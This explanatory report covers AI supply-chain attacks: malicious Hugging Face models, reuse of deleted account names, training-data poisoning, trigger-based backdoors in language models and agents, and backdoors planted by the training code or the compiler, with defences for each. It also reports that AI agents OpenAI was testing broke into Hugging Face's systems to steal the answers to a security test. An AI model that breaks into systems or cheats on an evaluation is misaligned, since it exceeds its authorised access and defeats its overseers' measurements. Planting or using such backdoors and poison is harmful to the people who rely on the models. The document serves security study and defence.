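More than a fifth of the flagged models appeared in somebody's code. The most popular one outside software testing, which sorts texts by sentiment, has more than 655,000 downloads, and its name appears in 449 GitHub projects and 82 Spaces. Other people had made 24 models from it, and only four of those had moved to safetensors.

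These figures measure exposure, and the number of people harmed could be far smaller. The flagged model with the most mentions, 976 in 350 projects, is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for automated tests. A program that names a flagged model may not open the dangerous file, because many models come in both pickle and safetensors versions. A scanner can also flag a file whose author meant no harm. Nguyen and colleagues describe the path from the sentiment model to the Spaces as a plausible risk and don't claim that anyone has used it.

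The 16,977 flagged models are also a small part of the hub. They make up at most about 1.2% of the model repositories Protect AI has scanned, which already numbered 1.4 million by April 2025.

The second half of the study examined what programmers do with the flagged models. The researchers selected 1,156 Python files from 817 projects, excluding test code. They replaced each flagged name with the same placeholder, mapped how it passed through the program, and used an algorithm to find the most frequent patterns. None of these patterns included checking where the model came from or making it safe before loading it. Programmers relied on the library's default settings or switched its protections off.

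An algorithm that looks for frequent patterns will miss a programmer who checks models in an unusual way. A company might also check a model once and copy it to its own storage, leaving no trace of the check in the program. Still, none of the common patterns includes a check, which suggests that few projects make one in their code. The warning appears on the model's Hugging Face page, which a programmer who copies a line of code from a tutorial may never visit.

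### When an account name changes hands

Such a line of code usually identifies a model by its publisher's account name and its own name, in the form `Author/ModelName`. Researchers at Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the same identifier can later refer to a different model. When someone deletes a Hugging Face account, its name becomes available again. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) describes how an attacker can register that account name, create a model with the old model's name and wait for other people's programs to download it.

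If a publisher deletes its account without transferring its models, programs that download them stop working until an attacker registers the old name, and someone may notice. A company takeover is more dangerous because the programs keep working. Suppose the developer of a vendor's base model joins a larger company, transfers its models to the new owner's account and deletes its own. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so the vendor has no reason to update its program. If an attacker then registers the old name and uploads a model under the same title, the redirect stops and the program's next download is the attacker's model, with no error to alert the vendor.

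Saraf and Balassiano tested this on Google's Vertex AI, a cloud service that lets customers run models from Hugging Face in a few steps. Google put a green check mark on models it had verified could run on the service. Some of these models came from accounts that no longer existed. The researchers registered one of those account names and uploaded a model containing code that gave them remote access. When they deployed the model through Vertex AI, they got into the container running it, although the container had limited access to the rest of Google's cloud. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where they obtained the permissions of the service running the model. They removed their code after each test.

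They also found thousands of open-source projects, some of them well known, that referred to models from abandoned accounts. Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data scientists, offered vulnerable models too. The researchers do not report any criminal use of the method. Google responded to their report in February 2025 by checking daily for models whose publishers have disappeared. Seven months later, after discussions with Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face, Saraf and Balassiano wrote that the risk still existed.

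The remedy is pinning by hash, which LiteLLM chose for its pipeline after March. Hugging Face stores models with Git, the version-control system programmers use for source code, which gives every saved version its own hash. A program that requests a version by its hash will get an error instead of the attacker's model. Saraf and Balassiano also suggest copying important models to private storage after checking them, so that later changes on the hub have no effect.

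Attackers can also give a malicious model a name that closely resembles a legitimate one. According to the anonymous security site infosecge, someone copied the description of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model in 2026 and published a malicious repository under a nearly identical name. As downloads grew, more people saw it in the hub's ranking of trending models. A download count includes everyone who was deceived, though a popular model may still be safer because more people have examined it.

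### Were hosted files altered in July 2026?

Because Google, Microsoft and Kaggle offer models from Hugging Face, a company can depend on the hub without visiting it. An intruder with enough access to the hub's own systems could replace a model under its real name, without needing an abandoned name or a lookalike. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into those systems. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's conclusion that the agents broke in to steal the answers to a security test.

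In its first statement, on 16 July, Hugging Face reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces. The company said it had also verified its own container images and published packages, but did not explain how.

Hugging Face published a longer report, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. The technology firm noze summarises its findings in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). The agents had accessed five datasets with solutions to security challenges and had read an internal database, but had never written to it. Hugging Face checked its container images and packages against their expected hashes and found that they matched. It also reviewed its source code and found no unauthorised changes, although the agents had obtained permission to change the code.

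The matching hashes are good evidence that the packages were not altered, provided that the agents could not also change the stored values. The other findings depend more on how complete the logs were. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that the company ruled out changes to the database only from the machines it examined. He also warns that the absence of a malicious package does not prove the absence of access that would have allowed one.

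There is less public evidence about the hosted models and datasets, which matter most to the shop assistant's vendor. The hash comparison that noze describes covered Hugging Face's own software, and neither noze's summary nor the statement of 16 July mentions a similar comparison for user-uploaded files. The agents appear to have wanted test answers, which they could steal without changing anyone's model. That makes tampering unlikely, but the inference rests only on their motive.

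According to noze, there was still no outside confirmation at the end of July. OpenAI (2026) said on 29 July that it was working with the security firm CrowdStrike to check its understanding of what its models had done in Hugging Face's network. Because CrowdStrike was advising OpenAI, whose agents had caused the incident, its confirmation would carry less weight than a fully independent investigation.

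A vendor that recorded the hashes of its base model's files before 9 July, when the intrusion began, can determine whether those files have changed by downloading the same version again and comparing the hashes. A vendor without this record could ask the original developer for the hashes, or compare the download with a copy that someone saved before that date.

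## Poisoned training data

*Data poisoning* means altering training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. It requires no access to the hub, the weights or the developer's computers. Checking the model's hash does not detect it, because a matching hash gives no information about the text and images on which the developer trained the base model. The attacker has to get the altered material into the dataset, and the material then has to affect a model that also learns from millions of ordinary documents. Experiments since 2023 suggest both are easier than most researchers assumed.

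### Buying the websites behind an image dataset

Hundreds of papers had studied how poisoned data affects a model, usually assuming that an attacker could insert it into the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined how an outsider could do this.

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with a caption for each picture. Their makers don't publish the pictures themselves because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. LAION-400M, for example, has 408 million entries. Anyone who wants to train on it runs a program that downloads every picture from its original website. This may happen months or years after the dataset was made, and by then an address may deliver something different from what the maker saw.

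Website owners lease their domain names, and when an owner stops paying, anyone can buy the name and put new pictures at the old addresses. About 0.71% of LAION-400M's pictures were on expired domains, some of which were for sale. At 2023 prices, 60 dollars a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of either LAION-400M or the similar COYO-700M, which is about 41,000 pictures in the first and 75,000 in the second. For 1,000 dollars, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.05% of LAION-400M or 0.10% of COYO-700M. Old datasets are the most exposed because more of their domains have lapsed, but new ones are also vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release 0.1% of its pictures were already on expired domains that together cost less than 1,000 dollars.

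The researchers bought six such domains for each of ten datasets, served no pictures from them and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. To measure the effect, they replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M, kept the captions and trained an image model on the result. In 60% of cases, the model put a chosen picture into the wrong category they had picked for it. The 1,000 pictures made up 0.00025% of the dataset, and an attacker could buy control of a far larger share for 60 dollars.

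### Editing Wikipedia before a snapshot

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and a malicious edit can end up in a model's training data even though volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes. Developers train on copies of the whole site that Wikipedia publishes on a schedule, twice a month for the English edition. If the edit is online when the copying program reaches the article, it stays in that copy for good, even if a volunteer later removes it from the live page.

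Carlini and colleagues found that the program that copies Wikipedia went through the articles in a fixed order and at a steady pace, so they could usually use the previous copy to predict to within about half an hour when it would reach a given article. About 32% of reversions took longer than an hour. From these two findings, they estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

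The researchers made no edits and worked from Wikipedia's public edit history. The real share would almost certainly be lower than their estimate, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans abusive accounts. But an attacker targeting only a few articles could beat the average by trying again after each reversion.

### Comment sections and anti-AI traps

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open training dataset, and almost all the rest come from the general web crawl. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) therefore studied comment sections as a way to poison ordinary web pages. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. In saved copies of those pages, they replaced real comments with poisoned ones and ran the programs that developers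 use to extract and filter text. The poison remained after extraction in 71.9% of cases, and 5.5% of the extracted pages passed the filters. Multiplying the three figures gives a 0.13% chance that an attempt on a random page will get poisoned text into the training data.

The calculation probably overstates the chance somewhat because it treats every page with comments as open to the attacker, although some sites require an account and moderators delete spam. Online advertisements also let outsiders put text on other people's pages, but they were useless for poisoning because crawlers do not save their content.

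In 2023 Carlini and colleagues searched two image datasets for signs that someone had already bought domains to poison the data, and found nothing malicious. Deliberate poison has since turned up in text datasets, and its makers advertise it. Some opponents of AI run *tarpits*, websites that trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages, or services that feed crawlers text and program code with intentional errors. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) traced the output of three such tools and found 564 documents in Common Crawl and one tarpit page in FineWeb, a cleaned dataset made from Common Crawl. Nobody has shown that these documents changed a model. They are scattered nonsense and errors rather than a coordinated attempt to teach one behaviour, but they entered the datasets by the same route that such an attempt would use.

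### How many documents an attacker needs

Earlier experiments on language models assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which is an enormous amount of text for a large model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the attacker needs that much. The work was a collaboration between the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

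The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights) from scratch. They trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, which earlier research had found to make the best use of computing power. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions and repeated every combination three times, producing 72 models.

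Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a fixed string of characters that served as the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. To test it, the researchers had each model continue 300 prompts with and without the trigger and compared the *perplexity* of the results. Perplexity rises as a text becomes less predictable to a language model, so random tokens score higher than coherent prose. The researchers counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

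The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, so the poison made up 0.00016% of its training data, or about one token in 620,000.

The next table compares this with what the attacker would have needed if success had depended on reaching 0.1% of the tokens.

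| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to reach 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

If an attack requires poisoning a certain percentage of the training data, a developer who trains on more data makes the attack harder, because the attacker must plant more documents. If it requires a fixed number of documents, more training data doesn't add to the attacker's work, and a larger crawl offers more places to plant them. Percentages are still useful for studying how much poisoning lowers a model's general quality, a separate question that *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) addresses.

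It is not settled why the extra clean text has so little effect. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution. The clean text also doesn't contain the trigger, so it probably does little to contradict what the model has learned about the trigger. The researchers saw the same pattern when they taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and when they fine-tuned a model to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger. In the fine-tuning tests, increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. That matters for a vendor that buys example dialogues from a labelling firm, because one dishonest annotator could write a fair number of them.

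At a success rate of 0.13% per page, an attacker who wanted to plant 250 documents through comments would have to try roughly 190,000 pages. Only about 6,300 of those would have a comment section. Graf and colleagues consider this well within reach of automated posting.

### Harmful behaviour, larger models and later training

In its summary, Anthropic limits the result to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour. A chatbot that produces gibberish after a strange string is a nuisance, and its user would notice at once. Souly and colleagues also tested no models larger than 13 billion parameters, and they did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When they continued training the language-switching model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened.

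Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to plant a backdoor that would trigger a much more harmful behaviour, downloading and running an attacker's program. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each and turned them into agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. One version of the trigger was a string that never occurs in normal text. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could come up in the ordinary work of that company's employees.

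The researchers poisoned 0.1% of the data. The backdoor survived all later training, which used only clean data and included example answers, preferred answers and practice on command-line tasks. With the file-path trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the malicious command in at least one of 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test prompts. With the rare string, it did so for 10.5%. This measure suits an attacker who gets many chances, but it overstates how reliably the backdoor works on a single attempt. A rate of 92.7% over 32 attempts is compatible with an average of only about 8% per attempt.

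The harmful backdoor also needed far more poison than the gibberish one. When the researchers cut the rate to 0.0005%, or 2,500 short documents totalling about 500,000 tokens, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts. Slightly less poison, 420,000 tokens, had reliably produced gibberish. The 1.4% comes from a single training run, and a run with twenty times as much poison scored only 0.8%, so the exact figure means little. The researchers did not test the file-path trigger at these low rates, and it might have done better. Still, these results do not show that 250 documents are enough to make an agent run malware. They also do not show whether the number of poisoned documents or their percentage matters for such behaviour, because every training set was the same size.

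The evidence is mixed on how model size affects poisoning. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the file-path backdoor grew stronger with size, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Graf and colleagues found the reverse for another kind of poison. They trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on comments that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. All the models picked up the bias, but after ordinary fine-tuning the smallest retained about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million parameters retained less than 15%.

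The difference may come from the trigger. Clean fine-tuning examples rarely or never contain it, so the model has no occasion to unlearn its response, whereas ordinary conversations can dilute a general preference. This explanation is a guess, and the two experiments also differ in their training data and in how they measured success. Neither used a model larger than 4 billion parameters, so applying their results to the much larger models in commercial use is still an extrapolation.

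### Filters and duplicates

Standard filters check for signs of bad writing, such as odd symbols, heavy repetition or the wrong language. They can remove poison that looks like junk but not a well-written falsehood. Poison Fountain, one of the services that Zhang and colleagues studied, produces program code, and 66.5% of its samples contained invented facts, misused functions or broken logic. A public filtering pipeline for code accepted 93.6% of the samples, compared with 95.0% of real code. Only 16.4% of the tarpit pages passed filtering at first, but a trivial change of punctuation raised that to 91.9%.

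Hu and colleagues' most effective documents would be hard to filter because they mentioned the link between trigger and command in passing, in the style of ordinary technical notes. They succeeded 92.7% of the time with file paths, compared with 3.2% for imitation conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger. A filter that searches for suspicious dialogues would catch the imitation conversations but could miss the more effective documents.

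Filters built to find poison have mixed results. *TraceGuard* (2026) compares several on 19 poisoned collections of captioned images. A common method that checks whether each picture fits its caption caught 36.5% of the poison on average. TraceGuard itself caught 98.4% but also discarded 5.4% of the clean pictures, which would be about 22 million in a dataset the size of LAION-400M. For text, *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a test with 100 poisoned examples hidden among 5,040 clean ones. Most versions of three anomaly detectors and an AI judge found none of the poison, and the best missed more than half.

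When an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned documents, a filter has to leave fewer than that number to stop it. If the attacker needs 250 documents to get through and a filter removes 99% of the poison, the attacker has to place 25,000, which makes the attack harder but does not rule it out. In *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks* (2026), a filter for spoken commands removed 99% of the poison but left 54 samples, and a few dozen were enough for the attack to start working.

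Some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages before training on them. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removes gibberish but preserves about two-thirds of poisoned claims about the world, presumably because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning.

Deduplication, which removes repeated documents, made no difference in Graf and colleagues' tests because each poisoned comment was part of a different page, so the documents as a whole were not duplicates. Comparing single paragraphs might catch an attacker who posts the same comment everywhere. It would not help against Hu and colleagues' poison, for which a language model wrote documents on thousands of topics in dozens of styles. Deduplication still helps by forcing the attacker to vary the text, but language models have made that easy.

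### Hashes in the index and trusted sources

For image datasets, Carlini and colleagues proposed adding each picture's hash to the index. The download program then discards any picture that doesn't match, so an attacker can't buy an expired domain and use it to insert different pictures. The researchers contacted the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six datasets now have published SHA-256 hashes: Conceptual Captions 3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. They also added an option to check hashes to img2dataset, the most popular download program. Three datasets that appeared after their paper, including Falcon RefinedWeb, came without hashes.

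Publishing hashes helps only if people compare them with the files they download. Two older collections of faces came with hashes, but nearly all the download programs in use ignored them. Checking can also reject harmless pictures, because websites resize and recompress images for ordinary reasons. Of the 3.3 million pictures in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original hash. Requiring exact matches would therefore discard 1.8 million pictures, most of which are probably fine. A fingerprint that tolerates small changes would keep them, but attackers can craft pictures that pass the check.

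A hash also records only the version of the data that the maintainer saw, which may already have contained bad data. LAION-5B turned out to include illegal images. For raw web text, there is often no earlier, clean version to compare with. Cesarano and Monperrus describe dataset-management programs such as DVC and lakeFS, which preserve the exact state of a dataset under a fixed reference. These programs let a developer find out later which data went into a model, but they preserve any poisoned data too. Signing the dataset, one of the defences that Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list, doesn't remove poisoned data that was already there either.

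Wikipedia needs a different remedy, because its articles are supposed to change. Carlini and colleagues suggested copying the articles for each snapshot in random order over 24 hours. If vandalism takes an average of 2.5 hours to detect, this would protect about 90% of articles from a random malicious edit. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot back for a day and apply any corrections from trusted editors before publishing it. They estimated that waiting five minutes would catch 50% of bad edits, and waiting a day would catch 90%. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs the site, acknowledged the weakness, but the paper mentions no change to the snapshots. Neither remedy would stop a subtle falsehood that editors overlook, and small language editions have fewer people to notice one.

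Developers can also prefer reputable sources, as Hu and colleagues recommend, which would reduce the influence of tarpits and anonymous pages. But strangers can add text to reputable sites too, including Wikipedia, which is about as reputable as public sources get, and newspaper websites that allow comments. The new owner of an expired domain also inherits the reputation it had under its previous owner. Developers of large models cannot be very selective, as the web crawl supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3. Leaving out comment sections and giving little weight to unknown sites seems more realistic than using only trusted sources.

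### Why benchmark scores stay normal

Poison that gets past these defences is unlikely to show up when the developer tests the finished model, because a benchmark's fixed questions rarely contain the trigger. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after their first stage of training, against 58.3% for the clean model. The poisoned agents never issued the malicious command on ordinary command-line tasks. Attackers have good reason to preserve normal performance, since a developer would not release a model that performed visibly worse.

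Guessing the trigger is rarely practical. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, strings that resembled the trigger mostly had no effect, so a tester would have to find almost the exact characters. The file-path trigger is easier to hit by accident, because it worked about as well on paths that were not in the training data. A company that tried the agent on its own computers before relying on it might see the malicious command, but a standard benchmark would not include the company's folder names.

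A bias without a trigger, like the preference for Boeing, is always present, but tests that don't cover the subject still miss it. Graf and colleagues detected it by swapping the two company names in otherwise identical sentences and checking which version the model rated as more likely. This works if the tester already suspects a particular pair of companies.

For agents, Hu and colleagues suggest checking each action before it runs, for example by allowing only approved commands or asking a person to confirm risky ones. Whatever the trigger, the attack has to end in a command, which a program can block. The shop's customer-service assistant, however, mostly produces text. If poisoned data had trained it to recommend a fraudulent refund page, a filter could block links to unknown sites, but false advice in plain text would look like any other answer.

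## Backdoors placed by the training algorithm or the compiler

Even if a developer's data is clean, the training program can put a backdoor in the model, and so can the compiler that turns the finished model into machine code for a particular chip. As with Thompson's C compiler, such a backdoor appears in neither the data nor the model's source code. For some simple kinds of model, cryptographers have proved that no practical inspection of the finished model would find it, provided certain mathematical problems are as hard to solve as they seem.

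### A bank that outsources its training

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a company called Snoogle to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on applications it kept back and finds it as accurate as Snoogle promised. But Snoogle could have built in a backdoor that gets any application approved after a few tiny changes, for example to the last digits of the requested amount. It could then sell those changes to people the bank would otherwise refuse.

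In the paper's definition, a backdoor consists of two algorithms. One trains the classifier and produces a secret key. The other uses the key to alter any input slightly so that the classifier gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is *undetectable* if no efficient algorithm can distinguish classifiers trained this way from honestly trained ones noticeably better than by guessing. "Efficient" excludes methods whose running time becomes impractically long as the problem grows, such as trying every possible key.

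The strength of this guarantee depends on what the tester can examine. A tester with *query access* can submit inputs and see the answers, like a customer of a closed model. A tester with *full access* also has the complete description of the model, including every weight.

### Two classifiers that give the same answers

A simplified version of the paper's introductory construction shows how queries can fail to detect a backdoor. Suppose each loan application contains 400 amounts of money, such as monthly income and spending over several years. Snoogle divides them into 40 groups of ten. In each group, it counts the amounts with an odd number of pence and notes whether that count is itself odd or even. Each application produces a row of 40 odds and evens.

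Snoogle picks one such row at random and keeps it secret. Classifier A has no backdoor. Classifier B gives the same answers as A, except that it approves any application whose row matches the secret one in all 40 places.

| Application | Places that match the secret row | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An applicant with a high income | 19 of 40 | Approve | Approve |
| An applicant deep in debt | 22 of 40 | Refuse | Refuse |
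| The same indebted applicant, with 18 amounts changed by a penny | 40 of 40 | Refuse | Approve |

There are 2^40 (about 1.1 trillion) possible rows. If the bank tries a million applications without knowing the secret row, its chance of finding one on which A and B differ is at most about one in 1.1 million. Someone who knows the row needs to change at most 40 amounts, each by a penny.

Anyone who opens classifier B can find the secret row, and anyone who collects enough doctored applications can work it out, because they all contain it. Goldwasser and colleagues solve the second problem with a digital signature. Certain digits of the application must form a valid signature of the rest. The model contains only the public key, and Snoogle keeps the secret one. Each doctored application has its own signature, so seeing a thousand of them doesn't help anyone produce another.

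Even a tester who reads all the weights cannot feasibly find an input on which A and B differ. The tester might still notice that a loan model contains a signature checker, which the construction does not hide. The input must also have room for a signature, which is much longer than 40 bits, so a short loan form may be too small, though an image is large enough.

### Hiding from someone who can read the weights

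To hide a backdoor from a tester with full access, the paper uses a simpler type of model, *random Fourier features*. It has one hidden layer, in which each unit computes cos(2π(g·x + b)). The input x is a list of numbers, g is a list of random numbers of the same length, b is another random number, and g·x means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Training leaves the random numbers fixed and sets only the weight given to each unit. The model's decision depends on whether the weighted sum of the units' outputs is positive or negative.

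Snoogle runs this algorithm faithfully on the bank's data but tampers with the random numbers. It chooses a secret list k and draws each g so that g·k falls very close to a whole number plus a half, such as 3.5. When someone adds k to an input, the value in the inner brackets rises by 3.5 and the cosine's angle turns by three and a half full circles, which reverses the sign of the result. This happens in every unit at once, so the weighted sum changes sign and the decision flips. (The proof assumes that the sum was not almost zero to begin with.)

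The doctored numbers look like ordinary random ones to anyone without k. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an efficient method for telling them apart would solve problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero.

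| Construction | Models it covers | What the tester can examine | What must be true for the proof to hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Any model with enough room in its input | Only the answers to queries | Unforgeable digital signatures exist |
| Random Fourier features | One hidden layer of random cosine units | Weights, training data and random numbers | Certain lattice problems are hard |
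| Random ReLU network | One hidden layer of random ReLU units | Weights, training data and random numbers | A statistical problem called sparse PCA is hard |

The cosine backdoor is easy to copy. Anyone who sees one input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get k, then use k on any input. The paper left open whether a backdoor can be both impossible to copy and hidden from someone with full access to the model.

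The theorems of Goldwasser and colleagues are narrower than their conclusion that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions. Their signature backdoor works in any model, but inspecting the weights may reveal it. The backdoors that remain undetectable under full inspection are in networks with one hidden layer of fixed random features, a result they call a proof of concept. A large language model has many layers, and training changes all of them.

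### What the bank could do during and after training

The bank could require Snoogle to prove mathematically that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. Such proofs exist, but producing one takes much more work than the training itself. The proof also would not rule out the cosine backdoor unless the bank supplied the random numbers or several independent servers generated them together. Finally, the proof helps only if the bank knows which algorithm to ask for, and it probably doesn't if it hired Snoogle for its expertise.

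Another possible defence is to train the delivered model a little further in the hope of damaging the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show that Snoogle can prevent this by building the network from three identical copies that vote on the answer. Changing any single weight affects at most one copy, so it never changes the vote. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts each weight according to how a small change in that weight alone would affect the result, so it leaves this network unchanged. However, someone who inspected the network would probably wonder why it had three copies.

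*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that a backdoor introduced only through poisoned data cannot have this cryptographic protection. Poisoning can install a backdoor only if the training procedure can learn to recognise the trigger from the poisoned examples, and a defender can then learn it too by running the same procedure on a similar set of examples. In Kaneko's tests on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction. This limit does not apply to Snoogle, because it controls the random numbers or the weights as well as the data.

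The defender in Kaneko's proof has the model's weights and as many examples as the attacker used, each marked as containing the trigger or not. A vendor testing a downloaded model normally has no examples of the trigger, so the result doesn't make an unknown trigger easier to find.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a defender might remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. It compares this to people washing their hands without first checking them for germs.

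The method comes from a trick for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds numbers correctly most of the time, but someone may have rigged it to get 17 + 25 wrong. The user picks a random number, say 5, and asks for 17 + 5 and 25 − 5, then for the sum of the two answers, 22 + 20. This gives 42 without ever asking the program the rigged question. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, as long as the program is wrong on only a small share of questions.

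Suppose a model scores credit applications, and the correct score is a *linear* function of the application, meaning a weighted sum of its fields plus a constant. The defender can then score a suspicious application, which an attacker may have carefully altered, without giving it to the model. The defender picks two random applications that lie on a straight line with the suspicious one, gets their scores from the model and uses them to calculate the third score. Each of the two is, on its own, as random as any ordinary application, so a model that is accurate on average will probably score both correctly. The defender repeats this with new pairs and takes the median of the calculated scores.

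The method requires the model to be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a small sample. The true relationship between inputs and outputs must also be close to a linear function, a polynomial or a "Fourier-heavy" function (a class that includes decision trees of limited depth), which the defender usually has to assume. The proofs also require inputs to be spread evenly over a known range, and real loan applications are not.

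Extending the line also magnifies small errors. In the basic version, the model's typical error can be no larger than the error the defender will accept divided by 20 times the number of fields. With 400 fields, a score correct to within one point requires a model that is correct to within 1/8,000 of a point on most applications. A refined version makes this requirement grow more slowly with the number of fields, but only if the noise in the true scores is harmless.

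These conditions rule out the shop's assistant, because nobody has a simple formula for a good reply to a customer. If the true relationship is linear, the bank could probably fit its own formula from past loans without hiring Snoogle. The paper is valuable mainly for showing that an undetectable backdoor need not be permanent. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day work on real models.

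A more widely applicable defence is *smoothing*, which adds random noise to several copies of the input and averages the model's answers. The 2022 paper proves that this neutralises changes much smaller than the noise. But more noise makes the model less accurate, and an attacker who knows how much noise the defender adds can use larger changes. The 2024 paper points out that an outside developer building a tax office's fraud detector could also make the model wrong about a favoured person's tax return and every similar return, so that the average would be wrong too.

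### Poison that exists only in memory

Snoogle controlled the whole training process, but an attacker can also plant a backdoor by changing only the loss function in somebody else's training code. This function calculates how far the model's answers are from the desired ones, and training adjusts the weights to reduce that distance.

In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) altered the loss function. During training, their code makes poisoned copies of the clean examples and calculates a second loss, which is low when the model responds to the trigger as the attacker wants. It balances the two losses so that the model does well at both its real task and the hidden one. The attack is "blind" because the attacker never sees the data, the running program or the finished model. The code could arrive in a package, as the LiteLLM malware did, or through a break-in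 at the training cluster.

The researchers planted backdoors in models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. These backdoors reacted to a single pixel or to a physical feature of the scene. Other backdoors switched a model to a hidden task that violated people's privacy, or worked without any change to the input.

Checking the stored dataset's hash or searching it for poison reveals nothing, because the poisoned copies exist only in memory during training. The code that defines the model's structure is also clean. *Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020) explains that ordinary software tests can pass too, because the loss for the main task behaves normally, and that many machine-learning projects have no tests of correctness.

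The loss code is ordinary source code, so reading it could expose the attack. But this takes an expert, and *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) notes that such code is hard to audit and test in practice. A developer could also independently write a simple version of the loss function and run both versions on the same examples. The hidden second loss should make the results differ.

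### Compilers that add a backdoor or switch one on

After training, a deep-learning compiler rearranges the model's calculations to run faster on a particular chip. *ImpNet* (Clifford et al., 2022) inserted a backdoor at this step. The backdoor responded to its trigger in 100% of tests on both image and text models and did not reduce their accuracy. The paper lists an average success rate of 92.7% and an accuracy loss of 2.4 percentage points for BadNets, an early attack that poisons the training data.

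When the compiler inserts the backdoor, it is present only in the compiled program, so checking the dataset, training code and weights, which are all clean, does not reveal it. Clifford and colleagues used Ghidra, a tool for analysing compiled programs, to examine a backdoored copy of the language model BERT. The program's overall structure had not changed, but one part, originally 12,000 lines long, had grown by about 600 lines. They consider detecting the backdoor from the compiled model generally intractable unless the inspector already knows the exact attack.

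A better check is to compile the same model on a second machine with a trusted copy of the compiler. Compilation is easier to repeat exactly than training, so the two outputs should match if the version and settings are the same, and an extra 600 lines would stand out. If someone has tampered with the official compiler, both copies will add the backdoor, and the vendor would need Wheeler's double-compiling method to check the compiler against its source.

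A compiler that nobody has tampered with can also introduce a backdoor, because compiled models round numbers slightly differently from the originals. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) uses this difference to build models that behave normally before compilation and have a working backdoor afterwards. In tests on six models with three compilers, the trigger worked every time. The paper also reports a search of 100 real-world models, 31 of which had inputs that could act as triggers in this way. Nobody had planted these triggers, which are a side effect of rounding.

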